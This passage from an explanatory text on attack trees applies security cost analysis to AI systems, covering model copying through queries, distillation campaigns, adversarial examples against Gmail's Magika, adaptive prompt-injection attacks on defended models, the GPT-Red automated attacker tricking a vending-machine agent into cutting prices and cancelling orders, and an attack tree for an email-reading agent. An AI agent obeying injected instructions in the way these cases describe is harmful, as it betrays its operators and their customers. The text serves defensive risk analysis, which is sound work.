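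| Copying through queries | Many ordinary-looking queries | What the model does and, ideally, what kind of data it learned from | Thousands to millions | A second model that behaves like the first | Limits on accounts, identity checks, less detailed answers |
| Poisoning open data | Misleading material where developers collect data | Which sources the developers use | One per training run | A model with a lasting fault | Vetting of sources, filtering, infrequent training |
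| Prompt injection | Text that a language model will read | What the application reads and which tools it has | One to many | An answer or action that the attacker chose | Training against attacks, filters, limits on tools |

Attackers can make up for knowing less about a model by making more attempts. Without a copy of the model, they have to learn from its answers, but with one they can prepare an adversarial example offline and submit it once.

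To copy a model, the attacker sends it inputs, records the outputs and trains a substitute on the pairs. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, found 97 papers that introduce methods for this, 47 of them aimed at image classifiers. Researchers measure the substitute's accuracy, which is the share of test inputs it gets right, and its fidelity, which is the share on which it agrees with the original. If the original gets 90 of 100 pictures right, a substitute that makes the same 10 mistakes has 90 per cent accuracy and 100 per cent fidelity. A substitute that gets 10 other pictures wrong is just as accurate, but its fidelity is only 80 per cent. An attacker who wants a cheap product needs accuracy, while one preparing an attack on the original cares more about a third measure, transferability, which is how often an adversarial example that fools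 the substitute also fools the original.

Poisoning gives the attacker the least feedback. A person who publishes misleading pictures doesn't know whether the developers will collect them, whether a filter will remove them or when the next training run will start. The attacker can test them on a small model first, but the target model may react differently.

Prompt injection needs no mathematics, since the attacker can write in plain language. The actions an attacker can then make an agent take depend on the agent's tools, which a later section covers.

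### Success is a rate

The success rate of a model-level attack changes with the model, the attacker's knowledge and the number of tries, whereas a bribe in the attack tree for the safe has a single price. In RAND's experiment with small photographs, for example, the attack did more damage the more the attacker knew.

The number of tries can matter much more. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the earlier rule for OR nodes gives the chance of at least one success in n tries:

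1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent try has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 tries give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 500 tries give more than 99 per cent. A leaf value of 1 per cent would therefore be right for a person with one chance at an office door, but far too low for a program that can send 500 emails.

Detection changes the calculation again. Suppose the defender notices each failed try with probability d and then shuts the attacker out. The chance of succeeding before that happens is:

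p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

A patient attacker eventually succeeds if nobody notices the failed attempts. But if p is 1 per cent and d is 5 per cent, even a patient attacker succeeds only about 17 per cent of the time.

In practice, attempts are rarely independent. A model that ignores a text once will probably ignore it again, so repeating it gains less than the formula suggests, but an attacker who learns from each failure can do better. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, an automated attacker reads each reply and changes its approach in the next round. It succeeded on its first turn in only 0 to 1 per cent of cases, so a one-turn test would reveal little about a persistent attacker.

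### Yamaguchi and Aoki's tree

*Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi and Aoki, 2023) adapted attack trees to adversarial examples by giving the machine-learning part of an attack its own kind of node. Each scenario in the tree is an AND node with two branches. One lists the methods that could produce the adversarial example, and the other lists the conventional steps, such as obtaining information about the model and putting stickers on a road sign.

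The probabilities combine as follows:

- A method's value is the error rate it causes in the model, multiplied by a score for how easy the method is to use.
- If several methods would work, the attacker picks the one with the highest value.
- The conventional steps must all succeed, so their probabilities multiply.
- A scenario's value is the method's value times that of the conventional steps.
- Higher up, each branch counts in proportion to how often attackers are expected to choose it.

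In an invented example, stickers fool the model on 80 per cent of test pictures and the method scores 0.7 for ease, so the two multiply to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The probability of obtaining the model is 0.05 and the probability of placing the stickers is 0.1, which multiply to 0.005. The scenario's value is 0.56 × 0.005 = 0.0028. If attackers choose this scenario a tenth of the time, it adds 0.00028 to the total.

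A second calculation finds the fewest queries that an attacker without the model's parameters would need. It adds up the queries for the steps in each scenario and takes the smallest total.

Yamaguchi and Aoki trained three image classifiers on public data and measured error rates on 50 test images:

| Classifier | Attacker's goal | Attack probability |
|---|---|---|
| Road signs | Make a car misread a stop sign | 5.39 × 10⁻⁵ (about 1 in 19,000) |
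| Chest X-rays for pneumonia | Cause a wrong diagnosis | 8.58 × 10⁻⁶ (about 1 in 117,000) |
| Items of clothing | Put an item in the wrong category | 1.05 × 10⁻³ (about 1 in 950) |

Only the error rates came from experiments. The researchers chose the other values, including probabilities of 0.01 to 0.1 for each conventional step. Two steps at 0.01 each make a scenario 10,000 times less likely, so the low totals are weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed in practice.

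Comparing defences for one system is a better use of the method, because the same assumptions apply to each. For the clothing classifier, the results were:

| Defence | Successes per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 105 |
| Adversarial training | 158 |
| Making a substitute model harder to train | 104 |
| Halving the chance of getting query access | 54 |
| Blocking accounts that send too many queries | 2.8 |
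| Adversarial training and blocking | 1.3 |

In adversarial training, developers train the model on adversarial examples with the correct labels. Here it stopped most attacks prepared on a substitute model, but one method that relies on queries became more successful. Queries counted as the easiest approach in the tree, so the total rose. Adding a query limit stopped that method and reduced the total to about one eightieth of its original value. Testing the model only against substitute-based attacks would have made adversarial training look like a clear improvement.

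The second calculation helped to set the limit. An attacker without the model's parameters needed at least 50 queries, and every method that builds its example through queries needed more. However, the calculation assumes that blocking an account stops the attacker, who might open another. The tree also records each method's error rate at one chosen number of queries, not how the rate grows with more queries, so it only partly solves the problem with ordinary leaves.

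### A malware detector in Gmail

A model-level route can arguably involve the least effort and risk. The attacker doesn't need to break in, because the system is designed to accept the input. Publishing a misleading web page or asking a chatbot many questions may be legal, even where it breaks a company's terms of use. A failed attempt can look like ordinary use, since an email that doesn't fool an AI agent looks like any other unwanted email. The attacker may also be able to reuse a successful attack on many targets.

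A test of Gmail supports part of this argument. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers from Google and elsewhere looked for a way to send malicious files past Gmail's scanners. Thorough scanning is slow, so Gmail first checks a file for known malware, then identifies its type and sends it to a specialised scanner. A small neural network called Magika helps to identify the type. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the PDF scanner may never examine it. The attacker then has to fool only Magika, which its developers had not designed to resist attack.

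Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same parameters as the public version, so attackers could get white-box access with a free download instead of the theft it usually requires. The researchers changed only bytes that didn't affect how a file worked. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify files 90 per cent of the time across seven common file types, and changing more bytes always worked. Magika reads at most 1,536 bytes of any file, so a small change can have a large effect.

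The 90 per cent success rate is for attacks on Magika alone. With Google's permission, the researchers also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to an account they controlled, and it arrived. To do this, they needed a PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't recognise, and they also had to fool Gmail's older file-type checks. They had to remove ".pdf" from the file's name as well, because Gmail otherwise appeared to send it to the PDF scanner whatever Magika decided. A recipient may be less willing or able to open a file without that ending. In an attack tree, all these conditions belong under an AND node with the attack on Magika.

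As a defence, the researchers trained a private version of Magika from a different random starting point. This cut the attack's success rate with 10 changed bytes from 90 to 35 per cent, but an attacker could raise it again by training more substitute models. Adversarial training reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary files, from 99 per cent to below 90 per cent at the strongest setting.

The defence that worked best uses a secret key to scramble the bytes before they reach the model. Even an attacker who trained 512 substitute models and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, though one who can query the real model many times can succeed more often. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

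The researchers acknowledge that counting changed bytes is an imperfect measure of an attacker's effort. Nobody looks at the bytes, so an attacker may be able to change 1,000 as easily as 10. The more meaningful increase is in the preparation required, which grows from downloading one model to training hundreds.

### Prompt injection against defended models

Defences against prompt injection have often looked almost perfect in tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, suspected that the tests were too easy because they often reused a fixed list of known attacks. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Some of these defences were against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model produce something its developers forbid.

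The researchers used four methods. One calculates promising changes to the text, much as attacks on images calculate changes to pixels. Another trains a language model to write attacks and rewards it when they succeed. A third keeps the best attempts and varies them. The fourth was an online contest with more than 500 participants.

Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time. Two of them try to keep the model focused on the user's request, by marking trusted text or by repeating the request after the untrusted text. Known attacks succeeded against these as little as 1 per cent of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 2 to 96 per cent. The most resistant of four separate detectors let 71 per cent of attacks through.

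Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time without the user's request to see whether it still takes the same actions, which would suggest that outside text is controlling it. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and one with full knowledge succeeded 95 per cent.

These figures show that the defences can fail against an attacker with plenty of computing power, which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues deliberately provided. They mention an older automated method that uses 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to produce about 20 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. An analyst who enters "95 per cent" at a leaf should therefore also enter the resources the search needed. The contest is better evidence that people can succeed with few resources, since the participants had limited information about the systems. On a selected set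 of cases, they collectively beat every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. But there were hundreds of participants, and a single attacker would probably do worse.

By July 2026 automated attackers had improved greatly. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI announced a model of that name that it had trained to attack other models. The model practised against defending models that were learning at the same time, so it had to keep finding new attacks. In the technical paper, also called *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker could change one tool result, such as a web page or an email, or a few unimportant files, and could test its attacks on the target a limited number of times.

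In scenarios from an earlier public contest, GPT-Red succeeded against the model GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent for human red-teamers. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order.

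OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, and training it took about as much computing as some of the company's largest training runs of that type. But GPT-5.5, an ordinary OpenAI model, did about as well as the human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and it did better when it could test its attacks on the target.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6, which became much harder to fool:

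- In direct injections, where the attacker writes to the model as a user, GPT-Red succeeded only 0.05 per cent of the time against the version called GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In indirect injections, where the attack is in something the model reads, its success rate was below 4 per cent in the contest scenarios. This probably overstates the risk, because the test left out the safeguards around the model.
- In harder tests, which used especially strong attacks or kinds of task left out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89 per cent of attacks.

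An attack success rate of 0.05 per cent may still be too high if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, 1,000 of them would give about a 39 per cent chance of at least one success. However, the model's failures may be concentrated in a few weak spots, and repeated attempts elsewhere would then achieve little.

A leaf value can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI reports that, on its hardest test of direct injection, its newer model had a sixth as many failures as its best model from four months earlier. An analyst should therefore record the model's version and the date beside each rate.

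### Copying models through ordinary accounts

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, but a competitor can use it to copy abilities without paying to develop them.

In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying its model Claude in this way. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

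| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

That is roughly 700 exchanges per account, and many of the individual requests could have come from a normal customer. The companies used resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned one, another replaced it. Attackers can weaken a limit on each account by using more accounts. Even a limit of 50 queries, the number in Yamaguchi and Aoki's example, would have allowed 24,000 accounts a total of 1.2 million queries.

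The copying left traces, mostly in the overall pattern of activity. Anthropic noticed repetitive requests, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and says it linked each campaign to the company behind it with high confidence. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new version within 24 hours.

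Later reports described larger campaigns. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reported nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that in September Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation.

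In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), three US agencies made similar accusations that month against six companies, calling distillation the core of the companies' AI development. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much China's wider AI industry depends on it. The accusers also have their own interests, since Anthropic competes with these companies. In the Chinese commentary *Anthropic之恶* ("The Evil of Anthropic"), TMTPost says the company's talk of AI safety looks more and more like a business.

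None of these reports gives the price of a campaign. Anthropic says distillation takes a fraction of the time and cost of independent development. The agencies say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data acquired through distillation. Distillation on this scale may therefore still be expensive, even though it costs less than independent development.

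The agencies recommend watching for unusual patterns of use, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. Altered answers could make the copied data less valuable, although the agencies say copiers already check the data's quality for signs of tampering. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that copiers can also buy other people's conversations with a model. This is harder to stop because the copiers then send no queries of their own, so there is no suspicious account to block.

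These campaigns don't fit neatly into one category. Copying through an account opened on the normal sign-up page is mainly a model-level route, because the company sells the same access to other customers, even though the false details breach the terms of use. But ClawBeat also mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained keys to the service. Copying with a stolen key is a network route and belongs on a separate branch, because different defences would stop it.

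### When the assumed access is the hard part

Despite more than a decade of research on adversarial examples, few real attackers are known to have computed them to harm a working system. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues give the usual explanation that attackers nearly always have an easier way. For example, someone who wants to fool an image classifier can change the image's brightness or try random pictures until one works.

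Many published attacks also assume access that a real attacker would lack. Oliynyk and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the papers on copying image classifiers clearly stated what the attacker knew and could do, so the reviewers had to infer most of it from the experiments. Many papers gave the attacker data from the same source as the original model's training data. Someone with that much suitable data might be able to train a good model without copying one.

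In other cases, the access an attack requires would let the attacker do something worse. One branch of Yamaguchi and Aoki's road-sign tree requires the attacker to alter pictures between the car's camera and its model while the car is moving. Anyone able to do that could replace the pictures entirely. Similarly, GPT-Red sometimes had access to the full record of the target's work after an attack, which helped it improve the next one. An outsider who could read this record for a real victim's agent might already be reading the victim's private data.

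An analyst can test for this problem by giving the access its own leaf. Let a be the cost of the access, m the cost of then fooling the model, and s the cost of the simplest other way to reach the same goal with that access. The two attacks cost a + m and a + s, so if s is less than m, fooling the model is never the cheapest choice, whatever the access costs. For example, if access costs $20,000, fooling the model $2,000 and replacing the pictures $100, an attacker who cares only about cost will replace the pictures, although one who needs to go unnoticed might pay the extra $1,900 to fool the model.

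The objection is strong against attacks that need a stolen model or control of the camera's connection. It was weaker against the attack on Magika, because Google had released the parameters publicly and downloading them didn't give anyone control of Gmail. It is weakest against prompt injection by email. Anyone can email an agent's public address, but that alone doesn't let them read the inbox or use the agent's tools. To do either, the sender has to fool the model or find another way in.

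## Why the cheapest route sets the security of the whole system

An attacker who can replace a camera's pictures has little reason to fool the model that processes them. Schneier's 2020 essay extends this reasoning to whole AI systems and supports it with the history of encryption.

### The comparison with encryption

Over several decades, academic researchers found mathematical attacks on many ciphers, including some they had thought secure. In practice, attackers mostly went around the ciphers, because everything around them was much less secure. Encryption protects nothing until someone writes it as code and runs it on a computer, and both steps introduce weaknesses that the mathematics doesn't have. A cipher that academics call broken may still be usable, because "broken" means only that some attack is faster than trying every key. That attack may be harder to repeat at scale than breaking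 into the computers.

A model is also mathematics that runs in software, and its training data is stored on a networked computer. In a model inversion attack, an attacker reconstructs training data from the model's answers to carefully chosen queries. Schneier argues that a system vulnerable to this is much more vulnerable to an intruder who exploits an unpatched flaw in ordinary software. He therefore predicts that most attacks will go around the model.

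Attackers plausibly prefer cheap routes, but whether the cheapest route usually avoids the model is an empirical question, and the comparison with encryption is weaker on this point. In the invented prices for PGP, breaking a cipher cost 5,000 times as much as the cheapest attack, and nobody has shown a similar margin for models. Schneier concedes that machine learning is nowhere near as mathematically sound as cryptography and calls it "a sloppy misunderstood mess". The forecast depends on the science improving, so it is strongest for a future in which models are hard to fool.

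Schneier's later writing on language models is less hopeful. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, quoted in Willison (2025), Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that security requires boundaries and that language models dissolve them, because nothing marks which text has authority over other text. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier on Security, 2026) also traces the problem to the models' architecture. If this is right, language models may never become as dependable as ciphers, and the 2020 forecast would not hold for them.

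In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security treat the cost of a successful attack as the best guide to whether it is realistic. They write that a reasonable attacker will very probably prefer an attack that avoids the AI if it is cheaper. But they add that once a defender blocks the cheaper attacks, the attacker will recalculate and may target the AI after all.

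*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a US National Academies report for the Air Force, also says that conventional threats frequently outweigh those specific to AI. It considers attacks that need unimpeded access to a model unlikely to be practical against a well-protected military system. But it warns that an enemy can alter a sensor's input without that access, and can prepare an attack on their own model and then use it against someone else's. Neither publication counts real attacks, so their views on what is usual are informed opinion.

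### The door lock with prices

The tree for the face-recognition lock shows how the recalculation works. All the prices are invented.

- Enter without permission (OR): $200
  - Physical: follow an employee in: $200
  - Network: add a false employee (AND): $1,600
    - Obtain an administrator's password: $1,500
    - Enrol a new face: $100
  - Model-level: pass for a real employee (AND): $5,000
    - Obtain a similar model and work out how to fool it: $4,950
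    - Make the glasses: $50
  - Mixed: fool the lock with a photograph (AND): $1,650
    - Obtain an administrator's password: $1,500
    - Switch off the liveness check: $100
    - Show the camera a photograph of an employee: $50

The owner reads about the printed glasses and installs a model that costs $50,000 to fool. The root stays at $200, because the attacker was never going to use the glasses. The owner does better by starting with the cheapest route:

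| Measures in place | Physical | Network | Model-level | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $1,600 | $5,000 | $200 |
| Hardened model only | $200 | $1,600 | $50,000 | $200 |
| Turnstile | $4,000 | $1,600 | $5,000 | $1,600 |
| Turnstile, stronger administrator login | $4,000 | $8,100 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Turnstile, stronger login, guard | $10,000 | $8,100 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| All of these and a hardened model | $10,000 | $8,100 | $50,000 | $8,100 |

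The table leaves out the mixed route, which always costs $50 more than the network route. Hardening the model helps only in the last row, where every other route costs more than $5,000.

A short rule gives the value of any single measure. Let c be the present cost of a route, c′ its cost after the measure, and m the cost of the cheapest other route. The root then rises by:

min(c′, m) − min(c, m)

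For the turnstile, this is min(4,000, 1,600) − min(200, 1,600), or $1,400, although the turnstile makes its own route $3,800 more expensive. Hardening the model adds nothing to the cost of the cheapest attack at the start, when m is $200, and adds $3,100 at the end, when m is $8,100. Even then, raising the cost of fooling the model to $8,100 would have added as much as raising it to $50,000.

The gain also depends on which measures the owner has already taken. A stronger login gains nothing by itself but gains $2,400 once the owner has installed the turnstile, so an owner who tested each measure alone would reject it. Hiring the guard first would gain $1,400, the same as the turnstile.

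The stronger login affects both routes that use the password, so they must count as one route under the rule. If, after installing the turnstile, the owner required a second person to approve every new face instead of strengthening the login, the attacker would switch to the photograph and the cost at the root would rise only from $1,600 to $1,650.

One measure can also defend against two unrelated routes. The costs in the table are for a guard who ignores odd glasses, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that a guard could compare each visitor with the picture that the system matched. Berghoff and colleagues suggest that one trained person watching several border-control gates could catch disguises that fool the software. If the guard also raised the cost of the model-level route to $9,000, the cost at the root would go straight from $4,000 to $8,100 without any change to the model.

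### From one door to many

Schneier's main reservation is that some attacks scale much better than others. Someone who can break a cipher can record everyone's encrypted messages and decrypt them later on their own computers. A hacker has to break into targets one at a time. Schneier thinks the US National Security Agency has the skill to break into anyone's computer, but it lacks the budget to break into everyone's, so strong encryption forces it to choose its targets. Schneier says attacks on models don't scale as well as attacks on ciphers but could scale better than hacking. They are also much safer for the attacker, who uses the system as its makers intended.

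The tree for one door hides this difference. Suppose that many unrelated companies use the same lock with the same model. The attacker spends the $4,950 once, and then needs only $50 at each door for glasses that imitate someone who works there. Entering N buildings costs 4,950 + 50N by the model-level route, 1,600N by the network route and 200N by the physical route:

| Buildings | Physical | Network | Model-level |
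|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $1,600 | $5,000 |
| 3 | $600 | $4,800 | $5,100 |
| 4 | $800 | $6,400 | $5,150 |
| 33 | $6,600 | $52,800 | $6,600 |
| 34 | $6,800 | $54,400 | $6,650 |
| 100 | $20,000 | $160,000 | $9,950 |

The model-level route is cheaper than the break-in once an attacker targets at least four buildings, and cheaper than following an employee in once the attacker targets at least 34. For an attacker who wants to enter all 100 buildings, the advice to the owners reverses. Turnstiles at every door would not make the cheapest attack more expensive, because that attack would still be the glasses at $9,950. If the manufacturer hardened the model so that the one-off cost of attacking it rose to $49,950, following employees in would become the cheapest attack, at $20,000.

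Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, defines a scalable attack as one whose total cost C grows much more slowly than the number of targets:

C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

The glasses meet this condition only for small numbers of buildings. Going from one building to two raises the cost by 1 per cent, but going from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it by 91 per cent, because the $50 spent at each door is by then most of the total. Herley excludes attacks that require physical proximity for the same reason, since getting close to a million people costs far more than getting close to one, a limit that doesn't apply to attacks by email.

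Attacks that don't target the model can scale too. Herley's examples of scalable attacks are phishing emails, viruses, worms and web pages that infect a visitor's browser, all of which work through ordinary software or by deceiving people. The malicious versions of LiteLLM reached thousands of computers through one package, so Schneier's picture of hackers who work on one target at a time is too simple. If all 100 locked doors belonged to one company and took their records from one management server, a single stolen password could open them all for $1,600, and the glasses would never be the cheapest choice. An analyst should therefore record the attacker's one-time cost and cost per target separately at each leaf.

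Scale has a drawback for the attacker too. Herley notes that attacks on millions of people are hard to hide and so attract more defence. If an attacker uses the glasses often enough for someone to notice, a single update to the shared model may stop them from working in every building that uses it.

Herley also questions the idea that the weakest link decides everything. It fits one defender facing one determined attacker, but Herley counted about two billion internet users and far fewer attackers, and most users neglect basic precautions without coming to regular harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) explains why with the example of a bank account that someone could get into by knowing the name of the owner's dog. This looks like an easy attack on one person, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. An attack on a large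 population has to make a profit on average, after paying for all the failures.

Someone who pays separately for each target must also work out whom to attack. In Herley's example, 1 person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs 1 attack in 20 to succeed. They then have to find some visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest:

(1/20) ÷ (1/10,000) = 500

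*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that targeted attackers need victims whose wealth is both visible and unusually large. A diamond dealer should therefore worry about the cheapest route into its own office, whatever it is. An ordinary office has more to fear from an attack that someone can repeat cheaply on thousands of offices without first finding out what each one holds.

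### Attackers who cannot use every route

The prices in an attack tree depend on the attacker. Someone who cannot travel to the building needs an accomplice, who might charge $2,000 to slip in behind an employee, because of the risk of getting caught, and another $200 to use a door that already recognises their face. The physical route then costs $2,200 and the network route $1,800, so the attacker will steal the password. A turnstile, the best first purchase against a local burglar, would not make this attack any more expensive.

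A person who will not break the law would not use any of the routes through the office door. In a different tree, the same restriction can leave only a route that attacks the model. For example, a rival manufacturer might want to copy the lock's model. It could steal a device for $500, break into the maker's computers for $3,000, or buy a lock and train a substitute on its answers for $6,000. If only the third route is lawful, the cost at the root rises from $500 to $6,000 for a rival that obeys the law. Making the model harder to copy through queries is the only measure that helps against that rival, though it gains nothing against a thief.

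### Adding the defender to the tree

So far, the owner's measures have appeared only as changes in price, but an attack-defence tree shows them as nodes. In *Attack–Defense Trees* (2012), Kordy, Mauw and colleagues use one kind of node for the attacker's goals and another for the defender's. Both kinds can have AND and OR branches, and any node can have a countermeasure from the other side. An attack with a countermeasure works only if the attacker carries it out and the countermeasure fails. Earlier defence trees allowed countermeasures only at the leaves, according to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013).

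A countermeasure can itself be countered, and defences often give attackers something new to attack. Kordy and colleagues describe a data centre that hires a security guard. The guard needs keys to every room, so an attacker can bribe or overpower the guard, or steal the keys. Remotely monitored video cameras could counter all three attacks. Similarly, requiring strong passwords defeats attackers who guess dictionary words, but it leads people to write their passwords down or reuse them for other accounts.

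The guard at the office door could have the same effect. In the earlier table, the guard is honest and raises the root from $4,000 to $5,000. If the guard has a key to a side entrance and would accept a bribe of $2,500, the root falls to $2,500, and hiring the guard has made the building cheaper to enter. A tree that records the guard only as a higher price for the physical route would not show this.

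Once each defence has its own price, a computer can look for the best set within a budget. Kordy and Wideł (2017), in *How well can I secure my system?*, give each defensive action k a variable xₖ, which is 1 if the defender pays for it and 0 if not. With a budget B, the choice must satisfy:

cost₁ × x₁ + cost₂ × x₂ + … + costₚ × xₚ ≤ B

The program can then minimise the number of attacks that still work, minimise the harm from the worst of them, or maximise what the attacker has to spend.

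In their example, Bob has 50 minutes to learn how to protect his Windows password from Eve. Eve can guess the password, or she can copy a file of scrambled passwords and unscramble it with a cracking program. Learning to choose a password that resists cracking would take Bob 60 minutes, which is more than he has. He could learn to encrypt his disk with a password in 20 minutes or with a key file in 30, and a 25-minute course would teach him not to type passwords while someone is watching. The program that selects defenses picks disk encryption with a password and the course, which take 45 minutes together. This combination stops all four versions of the file attack, which differ in how Eve tries to get past the encryption.

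But Eve can still guess, because the tree contains no countermeasure to guessing. If guessing is her cheapest attack, Bob has spent 45 minutes without raising the attack cost at the root. Minimising the number of remaining attacks is useful when many attackers each try something different. Against one attacker who looks for the cheapest route, Bob should aim to maximise her minimum cost, which would show him that none of his options helps.

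*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* describes how to calculate the best result for every possible defence budget at once. The method assumes that the defender acts first and that the attacker then sees the defences and picks the cheapest attack left. It keeps a set of defences only if no cheaper set makes the attacker pay at least as much. The sets it keeps form a Pareto front.

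For the office door, suppose that in the first year the stronger login costs the owner $500, the turnstile $3,000, the hardened model $20,000 and an honest guard $40,000. The guard makes the physical route cost $10,000 with or without the turnstile. There are 16 possible combinations of the four measures, but only five are worth considering:

| Owner spends | Measures | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|
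| $0 | None | $200 |
| $3,000 | Turnstile | $1,600 |
| $3,500 | Turnstile, stronger login | $4,000 |
| $40,500 | Stronger login, guard | $5,000 |
| $60,500 | Stronger login, guard, hardened model | $8,100 |

An owner with $20,000 could spend all of it on the hardened model and leave the root at $200, or spend $3,500 and raise the root to $4,000. The next improvement costs another $37,000 and raises the root by only $1,000, so many owners would sensibly stop at $4,000. The turnstile is no longer needed once there is a guard, but an owner who kept adding measures would not notice this.

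The method's developers also applied it to a published attack tree for stealing money from a bank account, either at a cash machine or online. They assigned the actions costs without units. With no defences, the cheapest attack costs 90. Spending 30 on covering the keypad raises this to 150, and spending another 20 on login codes sent by text message raises it to 165. A strong password is not worth buying at any budget.

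That calculation counts the cost of phishing twice, even though phishing can obtain both the user name and the password. When the researchers count it once, the cheapest attack costs 80 with no defences, 90 if the defender spends 20, and 140 if the defender spends 50. A defender with a budget of 20 would buy nothing based on the first calculation, but the second shows that spending 20 improves security slightly.

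## A complete tree for an AI agent that reads customer email

An AI agent that answers customer email receives text from strangers, which may include instructions meant for the model, whereas a face-recognition lock receives only a picture. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) draws and scores attack trees for an agent of this kind called OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's messages, files and command line.

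In their example, a developer runs an online booking service alone and has OpenClaw on a workstation. OpenClaw takes orders from the developer through the messaging app Telegram, and reads and answers customers' email. It can run commands, browse the web, edit files and query the live database of customers, bookings and invoices. The workstation also stores the database password and keys for other services. The business is invented, and the scores are the researchers' judgements, not measured success rates.

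### Four stages and four levels

MATRA stands for Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment. It has four stages:

1. **System analysis.** The analyst draws how data moves through the system, marks the trust boundaries and lists what needs protection. The booking service has seven such assets, including the database, the stored keys and the agent's long-term memory.
2. **Impact assessment.** The owner rates the harm as low, moderate or high if someone reads, changes or blocks each asset. The analyst keeps only attackers with a motive and a way in, here a malicious customer, a competitor and an opportunistic outsider, and adds accidents. This stage produced nine harmful outcomes, eight of them with a high impact.
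3. **Attack tree construction.** The analyst draws a tree for each outcome, using the drawing of the system and public catalogues of attacks on AI.
4. **Risk quantification.** The analyst scores the leaves and combines the scores.

Each tree has four levels:

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impact scenario | The harm, at the root | A customer steals other customers' records |
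| Objective | Something the attacker must achieve | Control the model |
| Technique | A general way to achieve it | Prompt injection through something the agent reads |
| Vector | That technique at one place in this system | Instructions hidden in a support email |

The root is an AND node, because the attacker needs every objective. Each objective is an OR node, and the vectors are the leaves.

### How the scores combine

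The analyst makes two judgements about each vector: whether the attacker has the skill it requires, and how likely it is to succeed against the controls already in place. A lookup table turns these into a likelihood of low, moderate or high. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the likelihoods of the vectors for one objective, and b₁, b₂ and so on are those for the other, the likelihood of the whole scenario is:

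min( max(a₁, a₂, …), max(b₁, b₂, …) )

The analyst rates likelihood and impact as low (1), moderate (2) or high (3). An attacker picks the most likely vector for each objective, so the analyst gives each objective the highest likelihood among its vectors. Every objective must succeed, so the likelihood of the whole attack is the lowest among the objectives. The analyst multiplies that likelihood by the impact to get the risk, which can be at most 9.

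Van hamme and colleagues use "weakest link" for the lowest value across the objectives, which belongs to the objective that is hardest for the attacker. The phrase usually means the easiest place to break in, as it does in Schneier's essay. The other half of the formula covers the easiest route by choosing the likeliest vector within an objective. An owner can lower the score by making just one objective unlikely, but has to deal with every vector for that objective, since the attacker will switch to any that remains.

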